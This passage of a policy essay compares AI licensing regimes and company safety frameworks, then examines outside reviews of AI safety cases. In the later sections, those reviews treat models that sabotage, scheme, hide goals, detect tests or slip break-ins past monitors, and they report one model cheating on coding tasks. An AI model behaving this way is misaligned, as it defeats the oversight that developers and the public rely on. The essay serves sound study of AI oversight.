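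If the evidence on that point is evenly balanced, a reactor company or a drug company would be denied approval. An AI developer can still release its system, because it has no burden of persuasion to meet, though developers have sometimes chosen to wait.

### Where a government can refuse

China comes closest to licensing. Since August 2023, a company there has had to complete a security assessment and register before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The company tests its own model and officials review the results. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company should have at least 2,000 test questions, and the model should give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, calls the registration process a licensing regime in which the state can veto products.

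Much of the Chinese assessment covers what the model says, for example about politics or ethnic groups. A company could pass it without showing that a monitor catches break-ins, and the company does not have to register a model that only its own staff use. Britain does not require a licence, and its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the developers. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to assess the risks themselves and report the results to a ministry.

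The US federal scheme, which President Trump created by executive order in June 2026, is voluntary (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). A developer may give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and officials measure its hacking abilities with a classified test. That test might show that the model can break into computers, but not whether the monitor would notice. The order says that nothing in the scheme authorises a mandatory licence. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, the administration could not lawfully have required a licence without a statute to support it, and the order invokes none.

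Ten days later the government blocked public access to two models anyway, using an export-control directive. The models were Fable 5 and Mythos 5, made by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, explains that another company had found a way around Fable's safeguards and alerted officials who had not been involved in the earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without saying what had changed.

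At the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. About twelve days later, the administration approved a broad release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing without authority from Congress.

That fairly describes the government's power, but companies normally know what they must prove to get a licence. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House does not plan to publish its framework. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), it was still unclear in October which models the framework covers. The rancher can at least cite section 50.43(e) against the reactor company. An outsider who doubts the monitor has no published standard to cite, and neither does a developer that thinks officials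 have treated it unfairly.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes the most detailed duties. Its strictest rules for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed that threshold. It must also evaluate the model, partly by having people try to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks.

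A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Under the safety chapter, the developer writes a model report before release. In it, the developer must justify the claim that the remaining risks are acceptable, describe the safety margin, and identify foreseeable conditions in which the justification would fail. Such a report is close to a safety case. For the monitor, the developer would have to explain why 300 staged break-ins are enough, and perhaps say that the argument fails if the model learns to recognise when it is being watched.

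The developer may release the model only if it has judged the risks acceptable, but it writes the criteria itself. The European Commission's AI Office should have the developer's report by the time the model goes on the market. The report can arrive up to 15 business days later if the developer has sent a shorter interim report and is acting in good faith. The AI Office does not have to read either report before the release.

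Independent outside evaluators must also test the model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. A company can skip this testing if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the full process. It can also do so if it searched early for evaluators and found nobody qualified. The Code's example of a proper search is an open call lasting 20 business days.

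In the second case, the developer must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. So under the Code, missing evidence counts against the developer, but the developer decides how much. The first exception is reasonable for a minor update. It is riskier when a developer compares two models on tests that both pass easily, since such tests may not reveal a real difference.

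Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can restrict a model's availability, order its withdrawal, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the developer can release the model before the Commission uses any of these powers. The Commission can order a company to reduce a risk only after the Commission's own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The outside researcher's suspicion about the monitor would probably not be enough. The Commission would need something like an actual break-in that the monitor missed, and it would have to produce that evidence after the model was already in use.

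### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

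By the time it releases a new model, the developer must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and describes how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require the developer to involve any. Normally every three months, the developer also sends the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, which gives the state some information about risks before release.

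California cannot block a model under SB 53. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation, such as making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk or ignoring the company's own framework. A developer that honestly reports weak evidence for its monitor breaks no rule if its framework allows the release.

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban. Even under the ban, the developer would have been the first to judge whether a risk was unreasonable, and the state would have had to prove otherwise in court.

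| | Who analyses the claim | When | Who receives the result | Can anyone block release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developer, usually with outside evaluators | Before release, with later updates | The Commission's AI Office | No advance approval, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California's SB 53 | Developer | By release; regular summaries for internal use | The public; the emergency services office for internal use | No |
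| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Developer | By release | The public and a new state office | No |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Government, for hacking ability, if the developer agrees | Up to 30 days before other partners get access | Federal agencies | Not under the order, though officials have used export controls |

### What the companies require of themselves

None of these laws sets a maximum level of risk. The developer chooses one, so its own policy largely determines how much evidence a release needs.

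In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic used to promise not to train or release models beyond certain capabilities without matching safeguards. It dropped much of that promise in the third version, from February 2026, arguing that if it stopped alone, less careful competitors would set the pace. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months explaining what dangers its models pose and why it considers them acceptable. If it releases a much more capable model between reports, it must publish an explanation of how that model changes the analysis.

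Anthropic's policy requires outside experts to review a risk report only in certain circumstances, depending partly on how capable the models are. Anthropic said in February that its models did not yet require such a review, although it had begun trying out the process. When a review is required, the experts see the report with few or no redactions and publish their assessment. They cannot veto a release, because Anthropic's chief executive and its "responsible scaling officer" decide whether to go ahead.

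OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, divides a model's life into research in a sealed environment, use by employees, and release to customers. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. The company has also introduced safety cases and requires stronger evidence of good behaviour during training. OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring at first, and more on the model's own behaviour as the model gets wider access.

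In the invented example, reviewers following OpenAI's procedure would raise the question about the monitor before employees used the model, which is an improvement over a review shortly before launch. But OpenAI says only that the reviewers' conclusions "may" go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, with oversight by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, is clearer about who decides. The advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and the board committee oversees the decision. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI has been rewriting the document since August, when it judged that a coming model might have reached the "critical" level for hacking, according to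 The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, reviews a model more fully when it reaches a "critical capability level", the point at which it could cause severe harm without extra protection. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company then writes a safety case before an external launch, and before some large internal deployments if the model could greatly speed up AI research. An internal governance body uses the case to decide whether the risk has been reduced to an acceptable level.

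So at all three companies, people who work for the developer or sit on its board accept the remaining risk, as Buhl and colleagues described for safety cases without a regulator. The people best placed to judge the monitor may well take part in that decision, but so do those responsible for the company's revenue. The owner of a computer that the model might break into has no representative.

The companies do sometimes hold back. OpenAI says it paused internal training and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its standards. Anthropic has delayed the first phase of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. These decisions set the companies back, which suggests that internal review is more than show. But each company is free to reverse its decision, and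 no rule requires competitors to do the same.

Companies' written policies also do not always match what they file with regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a separate document covering its duties under SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. Anthropic also wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its scaling policy. A company may have good reason to do this, such as wanting to promise more than the law requires without risking a fine each time it revises the promise. But a regulator may then be able to enforce only the document that promises less.

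### The White House Accord

In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI promised to bring in outside auditors. They did so in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump, who prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text at length. Each company commits to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the monitoring, have an independent outsider assess it, and put an independent board committee in charge of the results.

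The Accord is voluntary and adds no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), interpreted the Accord as a move away from the June order, under which the government would examine models before release.

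The White House met the companies on 3 December and announced deadlines. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have the board committee review compliance by the same date. A company that misses a deadline faces no stated penalty.

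Oddly, the auditors arrive a month before the minimum standards are due. They can spend that month learning how the company works, but they cannot yet check its controls against the standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government has also not appointed a common auditor or chosen a testing method. Six auditors could therefore apply six different tests.

The Accord also gives the auditor a narrow task, which is to check whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". An auditor could confirm that the monitor runs all day, raises an alarm at every staged break-in and sends the alarm to the right person, even if the monitor misses a kind of break-in that nobody staged. The Accord does not clearly require anyone outside the company to judge whether the intended controls are good enough.

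An audit of this kind is still useful because many failures are mundane. A simple check would have exposed the unfinished work in the Nimrod safety case. But under the Accord, an AI developer can release a model even if the audit finds problems.

### Proposals to shift the burden

Sexton wants the law to require an independent assessment of whether a model is safe to release before each launch, and to block the release if the model fails. His comparison with other products works for medicines and reactors, but it is a little loose because he also lists cars among the things the United States vets in advance, and carmakers certify their own.

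Sexton considers two bodies for the job. One is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government office that now tests models by agreement. Its budget is $15 million, and he thinks it needs at least $100 million. As a government office, it could easily use classified information, but it might be slow, and a president could pressure it.

The other option is a private auditor licensed by the government, called an independent verification organisation. These auditors might work faster and face less political pressure. But the developers would pay them, which would give them a reason to be lenient. The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had the same incentive, because Boeing paid them.

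The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, provides for such auditors. An auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton points out that the bill does not require anyone to decide, before a model is released, whether to block it. An auditor who thinks the monitor is as likely to fail as to work has probably not found an imminent catastrophic risk, so the developer could still release the model.

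In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law built on five principles.

The first is a required risk assessment covering internal training and use as well as release. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out mandatory tests, as the Greek news site InfoCom explains in *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Evaluators with employee-like access would work inside the companies. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help build its successors. The government could block the training or use of a model whose capabilities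 had passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

Anthropic is trying out a voluntary waiting period, but for only 14 days. The short period probably reflects competition more than a change of mind. According to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*, Amodei described even a six-week delay as very substantial when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waits alone falls behind its competitors, but a law would make them wait too.

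How Congress wrote the blocking power could decide the outcome, even with the same tests and auditors. If officials had to show that the safeguards were too weak, they would lose on evenly balanced evidence in the monitor example, as they would have under the American chemicals law of 1976. If the developer had to show that the safeguards worked before releasing a model above the capability limit, the developer would lose.

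An earlier draft from Anthropic seems closer to the first kind. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported in October that the draft would have let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. California uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk, but there they determine what a company must assess and disclose rather than what the government may stop.

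OpenAI's leaders have moved towards the second kind. Also on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and proposed that developers prove their safeguards before crossing the next threshold. In September, OpenAI had backed mandatory national safety rules based on capability, along with two California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors.

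The second kind of law is better for claims like the one about the monitor. A regulator can measure fairly directly whether a model is able to break into computers. It is harder to test whether the safeguard would hold, and the developer is the one that can stage 3,000 break-ins instead of 300, or pay outsiders to invent new ones. Like the reactor company with its bigger test rig, the developer has more reason to pay for that work if evenly balanced evidence keeps its product off the market.

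### Capture, queues and political control

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. He wrote that large laboratories can afford the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but businesses that build many small custom models cannot. *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of an Axios column, gives his argument and a common reply, that small models are dangerous too, particularly those that anyone can download and alter.

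That reply partly supports Sacks, because a law that covered small models would impose the costs he warns about. A better answer is to exempt them. SB 53 already limits its main duties to companies with revenue above $500 million, and a vetting law could do the same, though some small but dangerous models would then escape review. Sacks also has a point about motive, since Anthropic could gain from rules that it already largely follows. But many regulated companies ask for rules they find acceptable, and it is more useful to ask whether a given rule would make a dangerous release less likely.

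Sacks also objects to the delay that vetting would cause. In August he compared an earlier vetting proposal to a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that China would win while American models waited. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him saying that the FDA and FAA take years to approve new products. Sexton concedes that government agencies can be slow, while developers release new models every few months.

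GPT-5.6's release was delayed by about twelve days, which suggests that a government can move quickly when it wants to. But this is weak evidence about proper vetting, because nobody outside knows what officials examined. A thorough review of the monitor might take a few months. The formula for weighing a reactor's delay also applies here. Delay does little harm if the older model stays on sale and the new one is only somewhat better, but much more if the new model would help hospitals or defend computer networks. Giving network defenders early access, as Sexton proposes, would reduce that harm.

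The worry about China is harder to answer. American vetting would not slow a Chinese developer, and the White House's framework does not apply to open models once they have been released. Amodei replies that tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment would preserve the American lead and so give companies time to be careful. That argument may work if reviews delay releases by weeks or months, but it would be much less persuasive if they took years.

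Other critics worry more about abuse of the review power than about delay. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration able to hold up a company's revenue could extract concessions on its models' output. The Center for American Progress, which is usually on the other side of politics, imagines a president giving one party early access to a new model before an election. It proposes a temporary power to restrict models, with published reasons, a right to go to court and perhaps an override by Congress. This seems the right response, because the government has already shown it can take a model off the market without a vetting law. A statute would at least specify what a company had to prove and let a judge review a refusal.

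Other critics think Amodei is asking for too little. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely. A ban avoids the question of who must prove a model is safe, but only for the models it covers, and somebody would still have to decide which models those are.

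Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), who writes a widely read AI newsletter, supports required risk assessments but doubts that they would bind an unwilling company. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he asks who would audit the reports and decide whether they were good enough. He thinks any large developer could game such a report if it chose to, and cites Anthropic's separate filing for SB 53 as a sign that companies will write one document for the law and another for themselves.

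Embedded evaluators could help with this, as he acknowledges, because someone who works inside the company can compare the report with what the engineers believe. They would be more useful if the law blocked a release until their serious objections had been answered. The developer could answer an objection with a new test, and an independent official could decide whether the answer was good enough. For the monitor, this test might be a few weeks of outsiders trying to get a break-in past it.

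## What outside reviewers of AI safety cases have found

Suppose the AI developer with the break-in monitor invites outsiders to check its safety argument. They could review the argument, for example by asking whether 300 staged break-ins reveal much about real ones. Or they could assess the risk independently by choosing their own question, running their own tests and perhaps reporting a danger the developer never mentioned.

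Reviewing a developer's argument is quicker than assessing the model independently, because the developer has already collected the evidence and set out the reasoning. But the developer also chooses which risks the argument covers. If it covers only break-ins, a reviewer could approve every step and never consider whether the model leaks customers' files. Independent assessors can catch such omissions, but they need much more access and still depend on the developer for many of their facts.

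Much of the published work of both kinds comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

### Anthropic's pilot report

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a trial risk report on its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It argued that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible. It defined sabotage as a model acting on its own, against its developers' wishes, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic examined nine ways this might happen, such as a model corrupting the training data of its successors. It also argued more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable on long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its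 reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave the reviewers the full text of the report, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 had not reached the company's threshold for dangerous autonomy. It also gave them a draft critique by an internal team that looks for weaknesses in Anthropic's safety arguments.

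METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions and asked it to confirm or deny each one. One was that training had not quietly reduced a dangerous ability, which would make the model look safer than it was. Another was that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform in a test. METR asked Anthropic to let its staff read the answers, presumably so that an employee who knew better could object. METR also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers, but had managed only one interview by the time it finished. That interview turned up no substantial inconsistencies.

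Five follow-up requests came next. Four covered the accuracy of Anthropic's monitors, a "deceptive AI" persona in early versions of the model, the growth in computing power between models, and whether any employee had blown the whistle on the report. The other was about the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If training puts pressure on what a model writes there, innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence that the model is behaving well.

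Anthropic first answered that this pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer looks like an honest mistake. A reader of the published report could not have found it, and a reviewer who accepted the checklist answers without asking for details would have missed it. METR could not check everything, however. For example, it could not verify the estimates of computing power, so it relied on Anthropic's good faith for those.

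Anthropic also asked METR to comment on the passages it planned to remove from the public version. METR considered what kind of information Anthropic had cut and how much, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether any missing text mattered to METR's own disagreements with the report. It found the cuts small and reasonable. The only ones that affected its assessment concerned how much Opus 4 differed from its predecessor and from Opus 4.1. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers what sort of evidence it had withheld about those differences.

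This arrangement resembles a protective order in a reactor case. An NRC board can order a company to produce a document, but here Anthropic decided what METR would see.

An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version lists 9 and 3. A footnote explains that some issues in the final version were new, and that Anthropic had answered others in conversation or in writing. More than 11 of the original 23 objections must therefore have been dropped, but the drop doesn't show how many problems Anthropic fixed, because some objections were settled by explanations that the public never saw.

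Readers can also learn little from the counts about how close the report came to failing. METR calls an issue "significant" if it creates real uncertainty about a claim without threatening the main conclusion, and "critical" if it threatens that conclusion. It found no critical issues. Its main remaining worry was that the model might have bad tendencies that were not visible in its written reasoning. METR thought this unlikely, given the model's limited abilities, and agreed that the risk was low.

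### Claude Opus 4.6 and weeks of public use

Anthropic wrote a similar report on a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found the reasons less satisfactory this time.

METR's first major objection concerned Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour. A model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested, and may then behave differently than it would in real use. Anthropic generated new scenarios for each run to reduce this problem, but METR expected models to recognise those as artificial too. Anthropic therefore needed to show how often its model recognised the tests and how that affected its behaviour.

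METR also knew of bad behaviour that Anthropic's assessment had not caught. On METR's own software tasks, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the previous model. The comparison is rough because METR used different equipment and checks for the two models. Cheating on a programming task is much less serious than sabotage, but the missed cases made METR suspect that other problems had gone unnoticed.

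The second major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. A safety argument that relies on the model's weakness needs an upper limit on its abilities, and the main evidence for one was a small staff survey. Anthropic had also claimed it was very unlikely that Opus 4.6 could hide dangerous goals from the company's assessment. METR rated its agreement with that claim as "Uncertain".

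METR (2026) still accepted the conclusion, partly because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new abilities coming to light. It stated that it would have been less confident without this evidence.

When METR finished its review on 4 March, the model had been out for about four weeks. By the 3/n rule, four weeks without an incident rule out only rates above about 0.75 incidents a week, with 95% confidence. That is almost no help in assessing the risk of a catastrophe that might happen once in a century, or of one that takes months to develop. The weeks of use are better evidence about the model's abilities, because many people were trying to get as much as they could out of it, and someone would probably have noticed if it could do something startling.

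A reviewer working before release could not have had this evidence, because Anthropic's customers in effect supplied part of the proof that the model was safe to sell to them. This probably did no harm with Opus 4.6, but the method fails for the first dangerous model, because the missing evidence would then come from an accident.

Anthropic's private answers also changed the review. Anthropic disclosed that one experiment had flaws and that the model was probably less capable of covert side tasks than the published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained mistakes.

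After Anthropic revised its report in response to the first draft of the review, METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones. METR published both versions of the review and recommended the earlier one, which assessed Anthropic's original report. This is better than the 2025 footnote because readers can see which objections METR removed and judge whether it should have.

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the whole review. It did not use the veto, and the only redaction was a rewording of one minor issue. But when a company has a veto and several published reviews all agree with it, outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers rarely disagree or whether the company would block a harsher review. METR wants future agreements to drop the veto and let companies remove only sensitive information.

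### A survey of 16 employees

The staff survey was examined more closely in May. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 general risk report that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The company feared that a model able to automate research could speed up dangerous work in AI or other sciences. It reasoned that the risk was very low because Opus 4.6 could not replace even an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and the danger would appear in AI research before other fields.

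Most of the tests that might have shown whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher had become too easy for it, so Anthropic relied mainly on the judgment of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether the model could do this within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Eleven chose "unlikely", the lowest answer available, defined on the form as a chance below 50%. Three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

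METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several faults in this survey evidence. Someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 49% had to tick the same box, so even a unanimous "unlikely" would not have shown that the chance was very low. The survey's title and wording also suggested which answer the company expected. Anthropic followed up only with the employees whose answers implied more risk, so it would not have found out if any of the other 11 had misunderstood the question in the opposite direction.

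Anthropic also mistakenly counted a missing answer as a no, and METR (2026) objected. One of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. The reviewers had missed this in March, when they wrote that all five had changed their answers. They found out only through further correspondence with the company.

METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate, and that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed anyway because the conclusion was supported by its own tests and by months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a whole field. In a licensing case, this would be awkward for the applicant. The claim may well be true, but the company's own evidence did not meet its burden of persuasion, and the reviewer had to supply the missing support. METR could only publish its opinion, whereas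 a regulator could have sent the report back.

### DeepMind's case that Gemini could not scheme

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) records how six outsiders, led by Stephen Barrett, critiqued it.

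The six reviewers each spent about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. With nobody to ask in between, they spent much of their time reconstructing things DeepMind might already have had, such as an analysis of how the model could cause harm. They wrote that closer contact might have let them reject the case early and ask for the missing material.

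DeepMind did not state whether it had used the safety case in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as a research exercise, so the reviewers did not know which standard to apply. They judged it by the standard for a release decision, which requires showing why any open questions are tolerable. This may have been harsh, since a research paper can reasonably leave questions open.

The reviewers also could not tell where the model would run. The safety case covered "internal deployment", which might have meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. An error might waste a week of research if only a few teams used the model, but it could reach billions of people if the model were used across Google.

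The argument had two premises. The first was that, to cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and at least a basic awareness of its own situation, such as whether someone is testing it. The second was that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities, which DeepMind concluded after testing it for both. If both premises are true, Gemini could not cause severe harm by scheming.

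The reviewers thought the test results gave moderate support to the narrow claim that Gemini performed poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use. As an invented example, suppose a model without the ability fails the tests 90% of the time, and a model with it fails 60% of the time because the tests don't bring it out. Someone who started at even odds and saw a failure should be only 60% confident that the ability is missing (0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6). The reviewers published no such numbers because they found the probabilities too subjective to be worth stating.

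They also pointed out that the safety case might not stay true for long. It relied partly on the model not understanding its situation, but DeepMind was working to build that ability because it makes a model more useful to customers. The safety case should therefore have specified what observations would invalidate it.

### Does severe harm require great stealth?

Even with better tests, the argument would fail if its other premise was false. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight had been enough to stop all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI under comparable oversight would need to be as stealthy as those few people to succeed. DeepMind described its evidence as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph making this comparison.

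The reviewers looked for cases in which people had caused great damage without stealth. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases the people involved had access to an important system, and the usual controls failed to stop a bad change.

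These incidents weaken DeepMind's premise even though they were accidents and the premise was about deliberate sabotage. The premise relied on ordinary oversight to prevent severe harm, and here oversight did not prevent it. DeepMind could more plausibly reply that Google's controls may be better than those of the two companies. But it would then have to describe those controls and show that they work, and the published case did neither.

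The other difficulty is that DeepMind's safety case did not define "severe". Elsewhere the company had described severe harm as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and had added that society should decide which harms qualify. The reviewers answered that a developer must say what its own safety case covers. For their own review, they defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.

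By that definition, the CrowdStrike outage counts as severe harm, but Knight Capital's loss does not, since it was less than half the required amount. If severe harm means damage to humanity as a whole, the CrowdStrike outage probably doesn't count either, since most businesses soon recovered, and neither example refutes DeepMind's premise. So the dispute depends heavily on a definition that the safety case left out. CrowdStrike is still a strong counterexample to the broad claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind could make the weaker claim that they rarely do, but it would then need to estimate how rarely.

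### Recording doubts and answering them

A defeater is safety engineers' term for a specific reason to doubt a step in a safety case, such as the CrowdStrike outage. To find others, two members of the review team each questioned every step in one branch of DeepMind's argument, then criticised the other's list of defeaters. They attached the resulting defeaters to a diagram of the argument so that readers could see which conclusions each one affected.

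A bare list of doubts is not much use to the person who has to decide. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording the reason for each defeater, the assumptions behind it and how badly it could damage the argument. The record should also explain why anyone later dismissed it. For the CrowdStrike example, it might look like this:

| What to record | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Reason for doubt | One faulty update caused billions of dollars of damage without any stealth |
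| Assumption | A loss above $1 billion counts as severe harm |
| Effect on the argument | High, because a low score on stealth tests would no longer show that the model is safe |
| Grounds for dismissal | None yet; a stricter definition of severe harm might provide some |

Writing down the assumption shows that the two sides may be arguing about a definition. DeepMind, to its credit, had published several defeaters of its own. It then stated that its case would still hold in the near future, without estimating the remaining risk or explaining why it was acceptable.

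A later paper, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), tried to repair the case by relying more on controls around the model and less on the model's inability to do harm. Its table of remaining defeaters includes one that challenges the same premise about stealth, because an AI might act faster than its overseers can respond. The table rates this defeater as high in severity and marks it "Acknowledged, unresolved".

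The paper cautions that an open defeater does not mean the case will fail. This is fair, since a list with no open doubts might only mean that nobody looked hard. But somebody has to decide whether the system can be used while a doubt is open. The Nimrod aircraft kept flying while its safety case listed hazards that had not been fully addressed.

### Reviews that finish after release

All four reviews finished after the model was on the market. The dates for Opus 4.6 come partly from *Over eight months of progress in two*, an online analysis of Anthropic's models.

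| Argument under review | Model released | Review began | Review completed or published | Delay after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 5 months |
| Sabotage, Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 11 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 | 5 weeks |
| Automated research, Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 6 March 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 3 months |
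| Scheming, Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Not stated | 27 April 2026 | 10 months |

None of these reviews could have influenced the release decision for the model it examined. They could still improve the developer's next report. For example, METR suggested changes Anthropic could make if it ran the survey again, such as adding a "very unlikely" option for chances below 1%.

The delay also meant that reviewers were often examining a model that its maker had already surpassed. The May review covered Opus 4.6 and anything less capable, but Anthropic had released a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, according to company documentation quoted in *joanv's Shortform*. On one index of AI abilities, Mythos Preview was about 8 points ahead of Opus 4.6, a gain that had previously taken about six months. METR's published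 conclusion that the risk was very low therefore did not apply to the model that Anthropic's staff had by then been using for ten weeks.

The review took three months mostly because the reviewers worked part-time. Six people working one day a week put in about 78 working days, which would have taken them 13 days, or a little under three weeks, if they had worked full time. Waiting for the developer's answers would add to that, and the reviewers covered only one round of argument. Still, a developer that shared its draft safety case a month or two before launch could probably get a useful review in time.

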